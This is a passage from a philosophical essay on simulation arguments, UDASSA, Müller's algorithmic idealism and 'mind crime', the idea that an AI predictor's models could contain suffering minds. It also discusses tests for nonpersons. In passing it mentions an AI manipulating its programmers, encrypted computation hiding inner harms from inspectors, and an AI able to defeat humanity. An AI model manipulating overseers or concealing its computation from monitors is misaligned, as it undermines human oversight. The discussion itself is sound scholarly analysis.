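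Another reader compared Cannell to a bacterium arguing that the universe must be full of detailed simulations of bacteria. The reader thought that anyone with enough computing power to simulate a universe full of humans would prefer to simulate fewer, more complex beings. Cannell replied that he never expected humans to take up most of the computing. This is a good answer, because his argument depends on the ratio of simulated to unsimulated humans. If simulating a human takes little computing, an advanced civilisation could make that ratio high with a tiny share of its computing power.

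There was also a moral objection. If simulating a world like ours is wrong, and our descendants refuse to do it, then other civilisations with a past like ours probably refused too, and none of them is simulating us. This brings back Bostrom's second possibility. Cannell thought evolution would eventually eliminate any ethics that forbade accurate simulation, because simulation is so useful. But this assumes competition never ends, and a civilisation without rivals could keep its rules indefinitely.

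One comment proposed counting information processing instead of people. If beings in the original universe do 99 percent of it and simulated beings do 1 percent, a given "unit of consciousness" is probably in the original universe. But most of that 99 percent might belong to minds unlike ours. We already know that we are humans with a certain kind of history, and most beings in that position could still be simulated.

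### From 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent

Suppose there is one unsimulated human history, and predictors run 1,023 simulated ones, each with the same number of people as the original. If you are equally likely to be any of these people, the chance that you are simulated is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9 percent. In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2025) notes that this step from counting people to assigning a probability is hard to deny on the usual view of the world, because it seems to rest on a fairly innocent principle of indifference.

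A proposal called UDASSA treats a moment of experience as more likely to be yours the shorter the program that produces it, instead of assuming that you are equally likely to be anyone. The name combines "universal distribution", which is essentially Solomonoff's prior, with "absolute self-selection assumption", under which you think of yourself as a random selection from all moments of experience. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDASSA on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and the programmer Hal Finney and Paul Christiano later wrote in its favour, though Dai has since rejected it.

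Such a program might compute a universe and then use a locator to find the moment in it. Simulated and unsimulated people in the same universe share the first part, so only their locators differ. The locator for a simulated person may have to find a certain computer and interpret its memory. If this takes 20 more bits, each simulated history has $2^{-20}$ times the weight of the unsimulated one, and the simulated share is

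$$\frac{1{,}023\times 2^{-20}}{1+1{,}023\times 2^{-20}}\approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1 percent. With 10 extra bits instead of 20, the chances would be even.

The 20-bit figure is invented, and the result also depends on what the bits encode. Suppose 10 of them make the locator look for a simulation and the other 10 give the simulation's number, which is enough to number all 1,023. If there were a million simulations, numbering them would take 20 bits, and each would have a weight of $2^{-30}$. Their combined weight would still be about one thousandth of the unsimulated history's, so running more simulations would never make it more likely that we are in one.

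But perhaps the shortest locator just numbers all 1,024 histories, real and simulated together. Every history then takes 10 bits, and the simulated share is 99.9 percent again. Nobody knows what the shortest locator is, and it may depend on the choice of universal machine. UDASSA therefore shows that Cannell's conclusion doesn't follow from the number of simulations alone, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the simulated share.

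UDASSA does have one clear advantage over simple counting. If an infinite universe contains infinitely many simulated people and infinitely many unsimulated ones, counting gives no definite fraction who are simulated. UDASSA avoids this problem because the weights of the programs always add up to a finite total.

UDASSA can give very strange results, however. Suppose two people have identical experiences in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and their locators differ only in the room number. In binary these numbers are 1 and 10, so the second takes one more bit. If you are one of these people, UDASSA makes it twice as likely that you are in room 1 as in room 2. You should then accept a bet that pays $40 in room 1 and costs $60 in room 2, because you expect to gain about $6.67. The other person will accept it for the same reason, and together you will lose $20 every time.

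Some supporters of UDASSA treat its weights as a measure of how much they care about each person, instead of how likely they are to be that person. This avoids the claim that a short room number makes you more likely to be in that room, but it is hard to see why anyone should care less about a person whose room number is longer.

UDASSA also makes it puzzling that we are people at all. A single particle seems much easier to specify than a human being's experiences. A defender can reply that only beings with experiences can ask what they are, but then program length doesn't explain why we are people.

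### Belief and existence

None of this follows from AIXI's definition, although AIXI uses the same weights. In AIXI, the weight of a hypothesis is a degree of belief that the hypothesized program produces its observations. A weather forecaster who gives a storm a 10 percent chance doesn't think a tenth of a storm exists. AIXI could give a whole-universe hypothesis one millionth of its total weight without implying that the people in that universe are one millionth as real as we are.

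Evidence can also reduce a hypothesis's weight to zero. If a machine had already computed people while evaluating that hypothesis, the evidence wouldn't undo anything they had felt.

This matters for Cannell's argument, which concerns people whom predictors actually compute. The argument depends on how often a predictor runs a history, regardless of the weight it gives the result. A planner that simulates 1,023 ways of dealing with a planet will choose at most one of them, so at least 1,022 of the simulated histories will never happen outside the computer. So if we are in a predictor's model, we are probably in a plan that it rejected.

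### Running the same life twice

Suppose instead that the planner's 1,023 histories are identical up to the present day and differ only afterwards. If the planner computes the shared past once, there is one simulated past and one unsimulated past, and simple counting gives a 50 percent chance that we are simulated. If it computes the past separately for each plan, the chance is 99.9 percent, but only if running the same life again adds more experience.

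Bostrom has argued that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, even though the experiences are identical. The universe may be so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it. In that case, if duplicates added nothing, no one could prevent any suffering, because the same suffering would occur elsewhere anyway. This is a reason to hope that duplicates count, and perhaps to act as though they do, but it is less clearly evidence that they do. On Kosoy and Appel's test, the number of runs makes no difference.

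Bostrom also considers a computer that divides gradually. It runs a conscious program, and its wires are two atoms thick. Someone splits every wire lengthways and moves the halves apart, which leaves two thinner computers running the same program. If there was one experience before the split and there are two afterwards, the second must have begun at some point, but no single step seems important enough to have created it. Bostrom accepts that the number of experiences can be fractional, so the total could rise smoothly from one to two.

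Christiano suggested that UDASSA avoids the problem. A separate locator can point to each layer of atoms in the thick computer, so the two layers together have the same weight before and after the split. But this gives a simulated person twice as much weight on a computer with wires twice as thick, so she would have reason to pay for thicker wires even though she could never notice the difference.

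### Amounts of consciousness

Leuenberger's *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (2021) interprets a weight of this kind as an amount of consciousness. In the essay's main example, a scientist scans a philosopher's brain and simulates the philosopher in a copy of the same room. The two talk by video and agree that neither can tell who is the original. Each room has a red door and a blue door. The original gets a large sum of money for leaving by the red door and nothing for leaving by the blue one. The copy is tortured to death if it takes the red door and dies painlessly if it takes the blue one.

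To choose a door, Leuenberger compares the shortest programs that produce the philosopher's experience in the two cases. Each program computes the history of the universe, finds the philosopher's mind, works out from the physical events what the mind is computing, and derives the experience from that. The first and last steps are much the same for the original and the copy. Finding one mind among many takes few extra bits, as with Hutter's locator.

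The main difference is in the third part. Moving electric charges in a brain are already close to the activity of its neurons. In the computer, the program has to interpret binary currents through layers of software before it reaches the shapes and voltages of simulated neurons. If this takes just 20 extra bits, the odds are about a million to one that the philosopher is the original. Leuenberger expects the real difference to be much larger, so the philosopher takes the red door.

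The copy shares the philosopher's memories and way of reasoning, so it takes the red door too. Every time someone repeats the experiment, the philosopher gets rich and the copy is tortured. Leuenberger can reply that the copy is barely conscious, so its torture hardly matters. On this view, an ordinary computer simulation of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain, although a brain-like chip or a quantum computer could be more conscious. If so, Cannell's simulated people might outnumber us and still have only a tiny part of all human experience.

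Leuenberger argues from an ordinary case that the probabilities in the simulation case measure amounts of consciousness. If there are a thousand people at place A and ten at place B, and you don't know where you are, you are a hundred times as likely to be at A, which also has a hundred times as much consciousness. But probability and consciousness match here only because both depend on the number of people. If a reliable friend told you that you were at B, you would think it much less likely that you were at A, but the amount of consciousness at A would stay the same.

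The proposal also has odd consequences for encrypted computation. If someone encrypted the simulation with a random 128-bit key, the program that interprets it could become 128 bits longer, which would divide the copy's consciousness by about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The program might avoid the extra length by finding the key elsewhere in the universe, but then the copy could lose nearly all of its consciousness when somebody destroyed the last record of the key. Chalmers's definition of implementation does not have these consequences.

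### Müller's probabilistic zombies

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, gives the same mathematics a different role. He doesn't assume an external world. He describes an observer at a given moment by a finite string of binary digits, which contains all the information in the observer, conscious or not, including memories and present observations. His one postulate is that universal induction, Solomonoff's method of prediction, determines what the observer is likely to see next. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall even if it is too simple to believe anything, so this likelihood isn't a belief.

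Müller shows that such an observer will probably seem to live in an external world with simple, computable laws. He then asks whether other people in that world experience what they appear to experience. Suppose Alice expects to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow. The laws of her world give a probability that the Bob she sees will watch it, and universal induction from Bob's own string gives a probability that this will happen from his point of view. Müller proves that the two probabilities converge as Bob's string grows, if Bob survives forever and never forgets anything.

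If Bob's string is too simple, they can be very different, and Müller then calls the Bob whom Alice sees a "probabilistic zombie". He argues, without a full proof, that this happens when Bob's string takes far fewer bits to describe than the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it. If those took 11,000 bits, as in the earlier example, a simulated creature whose entire state took 1,000 bits would be a probabilistic zombie. A simulated human would need far more than 11,000 bits, so it wouldn't be a zombie by this rule.

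The name is misleading, because these beings may be conscious. Müller now calls them "probabilistic changelings" and gives an example set in the year 2178, in which a computer on your desk simulates a world with simple laws. You have been watching one of its inhabitants, Charlie, and you put a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The Charlie on your screen is astonished. But what Charlie will experience depends only on her own state, which you haven't touched, and nothing in that state makes a rabbit likely. From her point of view, Charlie will probably go on living in her ordinary world. The Charlie on your screen is now a changeling, who remembers Charlie's life and is as conscious as Charlie was.

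If this is right, Cannell's alien planners couldn't make it likely that we will experience their interventions, however many they simulated. Müller makes a similar point about Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random motions of matter, complete with false memories, and usually fall apart at once. Some theories of the universe imply that they vastly outnumber ordinary brains. Müller argues that you are your present state, which may occur in brains of both kinds, so it makes no literal sense to ask which of them you are. You can ask only what you will experience next, and universal induction predicts that life on Earth will continue as before, however many Boltzmann brains there are. By the same reasoning, a ratio of 1,023 simulated histories to one would have no bearing on what you should expect.

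The theory also implies that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end its inhabitants' lives from their own point of view. Nobody outside the simulation could check this. Müller makes the same point about a dying patient who pays a company to scan and simulate him. The simulated patient will say that he has just woken up from his deathbed, whether or not the original patient's experience has continued.

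Müller hopes that success in physics will give us reason to trust the theory in cases like these. He reports that the theory leads to some basic features of quantum theory, such as correlations between distant particles that can't be used to send signals. But physicists knew about these features long before his theory, and other theories account for them without giving up the external world.

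## Whether minds inside a model would be a moral problem

Unlike Müller, people who worry about minds inside models usually assume that switching off a simulation ends its inhabitants' lives. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI trying to understand people might form hypotheses detailed enough to be people. Finding the truth means rejecting many hypotheses, so a fast machine might create trillions of these people, each of whom would die when evidence refuted the hypothesis.

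### From refuted hypotheses to mind crime

Yudkowsky compared predicting people with predicting the planets. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with cycles and epicycles that bore little resemblance to the solar system. Later astronomers calculated the position of a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, and the remaining errors led them to Neptune. The predictions improved because the model had become more like the solar system. If the same is true of people, the best model of Yudkowsky would work much as his mind does, and it would claim to be conscious for much the same reason that he does.

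He expected AI designers to reply that a machine clever enough to build such a model would also be clever enough to avoid doing so, but he didn't think anyone knew this. The human mind may not be the simplest one that can have experiences, so a fairly primitive AI might create such a mind while trying to model its programmers.

*SI murders people. a lot* (Kaye, 2020) applies the worry to Solomonoff induction. Kaye assumes that a program can be a mind and that stopping it is murder. A baby knows less than an adult, so its mind should have a shorter program, and the search would reach it sooner. Kaye concludes that Solomonoff induction must never use programs more complex than the simplest artificial mind. Someone replied that few people regard Solomonoff induction as something to build, and Kaye doesn't expect such a disaster either. A limit on length would also be a crude safeguard. Xu guesses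 that a 128-bit program could compute an inhabited universe, while a plain list of a million camera readings is far longer and contains no minds.

Refuting a program doesn't stop it either. A computer that approximates the universal mixture stops refuted programs only to save time, and it may also stop programs that fit the data. In the earlier example of planning 20 cycles ahead, all 1,048,576 histories break off two seconds into the future. Once the agent has acted, half of them begin with an action it didn't take, and continuing those would serve no purpose. Anyone in them would die because the agent rejected a plan, even if the hypothesis was true.

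Bostrom later introduced the term "mind crime" for moral harm that an AI's own computation does to minds inside the AI. Arbital lists several ways this could happen without any model of a human. An AI might model alien civilisations that could be simulating it, or rely on a subsystem that was conscious. It might also examine possible future versions of itself, some of which could be conscious even if it wasn't. The number of victims wouldn't be limited to the number of people who exist, since a machine that considered a thousand versions of each of eight billion people would run eight trillion models.

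Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that regulators may have to monitor what happens entirely within an AI's private thought. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then discards its memories of the inspection. But they expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide, and an inspector without the key would see only noise, even if an encrypted observer was in pain. They would also allow a contented digital actor to play a suffering character, unless its method of acting creates an inner model of the character that really suffers.

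### Suffering, killing and use

Mind crime could involve three different wrongs: making a model-internal mind suffer, ending its life, and creating it only to use it. Each can occur without the others. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which the most efficient program for allocating a computer's memory is conscious but cannot feel pleasure or pain. Its copies would die without suffering whenever the system replaced them. A simulated man with a toothache would suffer without dying if the simulation never stopped. A company might create a happy mind solely to forecast sales, then let it go on living.

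A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, counts the toothache directly. A painless death matters to her only because of the happiness it prevents, and she has no objection to using the happy forecaster. A negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, would not object to a painless death but would object to creating any life with pain in it. Someone who thinks that what matters is satisfying desires would say killing is bad if the victim wanted to go on living. In a thought experiment on Arbital, readers imagine learning that they are part of a superintelligence's thoughts about how life might evolve, and that it is about to stop thinking about them because they haven't produced enough useful information.

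People who believe in rights, or who agree with Immanuel Kant that we must never treat a person merely as a means, object to both the killing and the use, even if the victim is happy. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. But a model of a person can't consent before it exists, and asking it afterwards means running it. Its consent might also be worth little, because a designer could create a mind that welcomed misery. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore avoid creating any mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of being created.

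Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013) makes a related objection to deliberate simulation. It argues that a civilisation able to simulate conscious people would almost certainly have escaped pain and death, and would bring both back by simulating its ancestors. A predictor could do the same without intending to, in which case its builders would be to blame if they knew or should have known the risk.

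These theories also differ on who can be a victim. A reader of the Arbital article complained that it switches between "sentient", which covers at least all mammals, and "sapient", which means intelligent. The choice matters for whole-universe hypotheses because, if life evolves in one of them, most of its conscious inhabitants may be something like fish or mice, and a rule that protects only persons would exclude nearly all the suffering.

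### Painless endings and stored lives

On most views of death, death is bad because it takes away the longer life someone could have had. A mind inside a model could lose that longer life even if its end were painless. A common reply is that a painless end harms nobody, because the mind would never have existed without the model. This reply compares the mind's short life with no life at all, but once the mind exists, its short life can also be compared with a longer one. Similarly, creating a child doesn't give parents the right to kill it painlessly.

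A mind inside a model that lasts two seconds could still have plans for the future, though perhaps not if it starts from nothing. A detailed model of a forty-year-old engineer starts with his memories and intentions, so the simulated engineer could already want to see his daughter graduate. The inhabitants of a whole-universe hypothesis would have lived through everything that led up to those two seconds.

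When the computer stops a history, some of the lives in it continue in other histories. The creature in a distant galaxy goes through the same two seconds in all 1,048,576 histories. If the computer stops all but one, the creature can still carry out its plans in the one that remains. Someone who thinks ending a life is bad because it thwarts desires may see no loss in this, but a utilitarian who counts each copy's happiness separately will see an enormous one.

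Another reply is that nobody has to die, because a computer can save a mind's state and resume it later. Bostrom and Shulman recommend something like this for the most advanced current AI systems. They would ideally save the full state of every run when it ends, and suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of the budget on storage might be reasonable. If saving the full state costs too much, they would keep enough information to reconstruct it exactly, such as the trained model, the random seeds and what users typed.

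If a hypothesis doesn't involve chance, recovering the inhabitants of the universe it describes takes very little information. In the example with invented numbers, 11,000 bits specify a universe, and a list of the agent's actions and a count of steps fix the state in which the computer stopped. But to reach that state again, the computer would have to rerun the inhabitants' history from the beginning, including all their suffering. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. If they are right, reviving people this way would double their past suffering, which saving the final state would avoid.

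Saving a state also helps only if someone eventually resumes it. A predictor that rejects a trillion models a day would build up a backlog of saved minds, and its owner would have little reason to use computing time to run them. Even a perfect archive would not undo any agony a mind felt while it ran.

### The size of the future

Arbital mentions the option of ignoring the problem until humanity has spread to other stars, because the harm would be small compared with everything at stake in the future. Suppose the future could contain $10^{30}$ lives, and that avoiding mind crime would lower the chance of reaching it by one in a million. The precaution would then cost an expected

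$$10^{-6}\times 10^{30} = 10^{24}$$

lives, a trillion times more than a trillion models.

Someone who believes in rights won't accept this calculation, because it permits killing whenever the benefit is large enough. It should also worry a utilitarian, because it would justify killing everyone now alive if that raised the chance of that future by one in a million and left someone able to bring it about. Yudkowsky granted that the future might outweigh the deaths, but thought that anyone who would hesitate to kill a million people with a nuclear weapon should hesitate here too.

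The harm might also grow with the number of future people. If predictors modelled each of those $10^{30}$ people in detail a thousand times, the models would outnumber the people. The argument is therefore strongest for a short period of negligence that ends before such modelling becomes routine. Arbital adds that the argument may backfire if we are in a simulation ourselves, presumably because our own simulators could have reasoned the same way.

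### If every life runs anyway

Moravec's view that a simulation only observes suffering that exists anyway would mean that none of the three wrongs occurs, but it depends on his belief that all possible worlds exist. *The Cacophony Hypothesis* reaches a similar conclusion with an argument much like Putnam's about the rock. It argues that everything already simulates everyone if the right computation is enough for a mind and every interpretation of a computer's digits or a clap of the hands is equally good.

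Suppose a malicious AI threatens to hurt a simulated copy of you. According to the essay, under another set of rules the same transistors simulate a copy that feels pleasure whenever the first feels pain. If the AI relents, the second copy suffers instead, so the AI can only choose which copy to show you.

A reader replied, as Putnam's critics had, that one would have to work out the simulation first to know how to read it. This also explains what is wrong with the second copy of you. Rules that turned a record of someone in agony into the inner life of someone enjoying himself would have to include the workings of a happy mind, and nothing runs those rules. The essay concedes that if its argument is wrong, treating simulated minds as incapable of suffering would have extreme consequences, while treating them with too much respect would have milder ones.

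The problem is harder, even without strange readings, if something like Schmidhuber's Great Programmer really runs every program. Every computable life would then occur whatever we do. The amount of suffering would be infinite, and adding or removing one toothache wouldn't change the total.

One possible solution is to compare outcomes person by person instead of adding up everyone's welfare. If infinitely many people have headaches and you give one of them a painkiller, infinitely many headaches remain, but she is better off and nobody is worse off. Stopping a cruel simulation improves the world in the same way, as long as each run of a life counts separately. If duplicates add nothing, as on Kosoy and Appel's test, stopping the simulation spares nobody. But if our physics is computable, nobody could then prevent suffering outside simulations either, as in Bostrom's argument about duplicates.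 The view that duplicates add nothing therefore gives no special reason to ignore suffering in a model.

### A test for what is not a person

A designer who can't tell which models are people might still be able to identify some that certainly aren't. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* describes a test that labels a program either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The test may return "don't know" for any number of programs that aren't people, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for one that is. Yudkowsky, who proposed the idea in 2008, thought this didn't require a full explanation of consciousness, only enough understanding to recognise when it is absent.

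To be useful, a nonperson predicate has to clear enough programs to build a capable AI from them, including some that predict people reasonably well. A test that always answers "don't know", or that clears only obvious nonpersons such as rocks, never makes a mistake but doesn't help build such an AI.

The test could start by clearing any program confined to 1,000 bits of memory, with the computer stopping any program that tries to use more. That is enough memory for a Game of Life grid of 31 by 31 cells, or for a pedestrian's position and speed, but it is hard to believe that a person would fit. Bostrom and Shulman agree that a significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation and complexity. But they note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that very simple systems are conscious to some degree, so even this test relies on a disputed claim.

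Ruling out consciousness in larger programs requires knowing more about what consciousness involves, and *AI and Consciousness* argues that experts lack this knowledge. It cites a 2017 article in which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, a leading advocate of global workspace theory, and two collaborators argued that a few simple changes could make self-driving cars conscious. A test that took this theory into account might have to return "don't know" for a program that drives through traffic.

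Several tests can be used together. If no test ever clears a program that contains a person, a program is safe when any one test clears it, so each new test adds to the list of usable programs. Each new test also adds a chance of error. If each of twenty tests independently had a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be about 18 percent.

Even a small flaw in a test for conscious models can matter a lot, because a predictor looks for accurate models. Suppose it considers a million models of the engineer, 10,000 of which are people, including all the most accurate ones. A test removes all but ten of the 10,000. The predictor then chooses the most accurate model left, which is probably one of the ten, whereas a random choice would pick a person only about once in 99,000 tries. According to Arbital, the main worry about such tests is that if one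 blocks the direct ways of modelling humans, the next best way is unusually likely to be conscious too.

For similar reasons, a test can't clear a whole class of programs because they deal with a harmless subject. Arbital points out that an enormous system of bodies moving under gravity could encode a computer that simulates people, even though modelling gravity in the solar system seems safe. So the test has to examine the system's starting state or limit its size, as well as check its laws.

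### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, might seem to rule out any such test. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning how its outputs depend on its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no general method can determine for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no general method can determine whether a program squares its input. Given any program q, we can write a new program that first runs q and then, if q stops, squares its own input. The new program squares its input only if q stops, so a method that could always recognise squaring could also determine whether any program stops, which no general method can do.

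Rice's theorem doesn't cover every property of a program. For example, we can check whether a program has fewer than 100 instructions by counting them. Consciousness may also fall outside the theorem, because it may depend on how a program computes its outputs. A program that simulates a universe step by step computes the same function as a finished table of the same outputs, but under Chalmers's definition only the first runs the inhabitants. If the right outputs were enough for consciousness, the theorem would apply directly.

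Even if the theorem doesn't apply, a perfect test is still impossible. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no general method can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in whole numbers. Imagine a program that tries one combination of numbers after another in such an equation and, if it ever finds a solution, computes a person's life. Assuming that the search itself doesn't create anyone, the program runs a person only if the equation has a solution. A test that was always right about whether programs run people could therefore do what Matiyasevich proved impossible. (One of Arbital's readers did suspect that a large enough multiplication would accidentally create sentient life, but offered this only as an intuition.)

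A nonperson predicate avoids the problem by returning "don't know" for programs it can't classify. The same approach works for testing whether programs stop. A checker that clears every program without loops or backward jumps, and returns "don't know" for the rest, is never wrong, although it leaves many programs that do stop undecided. The mathematics limits how many programs a reliable test can clear, but doesn't rule out a useful test.

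Real predictors also stop every program after some number of steps. A computer can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for that long. But running the program might create the person that the test is meant to protect.

Bogdan Butnaru pointed out in a comment on Arbital's article that testing a program for consciousness could itself do the harm the test is meant to prevent. If the test involves running the program and asking it whether it feels conscious, any harm from running it has been done by the time it answers. Less direct analysis could do the same, and a complicated test might create a person even when the program being examined would not. Using the test to check itself doesn't help, because someone would first have to know that this check was safe.

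The designers would need a first test that they could verify without a computer. The memory limit might work, since enforcing it requires little more than counting. They could use it to clear a slightly more sophisticated second test, provided that the second test stayed within 1,000 bits on every program it examined, and then use the second test to clear a third. Nobody knows whether such a series would ever reach a test that could clear a good model of a human being.

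### What a predictor would lose

Solomonoff's guarantee depends on the hypotheses in the mixture. In the earlier example, a universe of 11,000 bits predicts the camera perfectly, while a direct model starts at 1,000 bits and adds 0.01 bit for every digit. Suppose the test rejects the universe and clears the direct model. After 100 million digits, the guarantee that the total error would stay below 11,000 bits has become

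$$1{,}000 + 0.01\times 100{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}001{,}000 \text{ bits}.$$

That is still only about 0.01 bit per digit, and the predictor would be right nearly all the time. But its errors would probably cluster around what people say and do, which is often what its owner most wants to know.

Removing every hypothesis with people in it would give those hypotheses zero weight, which no evidence could raise. The predictor would then assign zero probability to a world like ours, even if it were in one. A milder rule would leave these hypotheses in the mixture and forbid only certain ways of evaluating them. The predictor could then give some weight to a universe with an engineer in it and estimate what he would do from a few facts about him, though such estimates would be less accurate.

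An agent that models people poorly could also harm real people. If its model of a man contains only his position and speed, it may not foresee that a blow from its arm will leave him in pain for a month. But Arbital lists an AI limited in roughly this way among the possible remedies, and notes that it would also be less able to manipulate its programmers.

A more ambitious remedy is to make the minds in the models happy. Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to spend nearly all their time above the point where experience is neither good nor bad, and never to fall far below it. This is a sensible aim for minds that someone designs, but a predictor's models have to resemble the people they describe. If the engineer is grieving, a cheerful model of him will predict his behavior poorly.

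### Whether an AI could learn in time

Arbital warns that if we asked a capable AI which computations are people, it might run some of those computations before it could answer. To predict what we would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, the AI might simulate us thinking for a thousand years. We could ask safely only if the AI already knew which computations to avoid.

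Christiano doubted that this was a real obstacle. He had argued that an AI could recognise the worst cases with only a rough understanding of what Yudkowsky would object to. He also thought a well-designed AI would have preferences about its own thinking and choose its thoughts as carefully as its actions, rather than think of a computation and then submit it to a separate test. It could often recognise a problematic computation by its purpose. If it was about to run something to predict what a person would do, that alone would be a reason for caution. It could also avoid borderline cases, as long as it didn't have to give up too much to do so.

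Yudkowsky thought that judging these cases reliably was almost as hard as building a safe AI. Suppose the AI has learnt a definition of a person that covers most cases but misses some. When it searches for the best way to predict someone, it is unusually likely to find one of the cases the definition misses, perhaps an ordinary mind in a disguised form. A better definition would cover those cases, but he feared that the AI could get one only by simulating people. He asked Christiano to say which abilities the AI would develop, and in what order, so that it never had to simulate people.

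Christiano answered that an AI's ability to judge whether its models are people should keep pace with its ability to model people in great detail, because it can use the same understanding for both. He added that an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity but unable to reason about what we would object to would be catastrophic for other reasons, so its designers would have to solve this problem anyway. This argument is persuasive for an AI that already reasons about people in general terms and cares what they think, but less so for a system that learns by trial and error, since training might produce detailed models long before any part of the system could recognise them as minds.

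Christiano's argument is also weaker for minds simpler than a human's. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI systems to reach a moral status comparable to that of animals before one comparable to that of humans. If the minds inside models develop in the same order, the first to suffer may be crude models of people or detailed models of mice. An AI that had learnt only what humans would object to on their own behalf could run a great many of these before detecting a problem.
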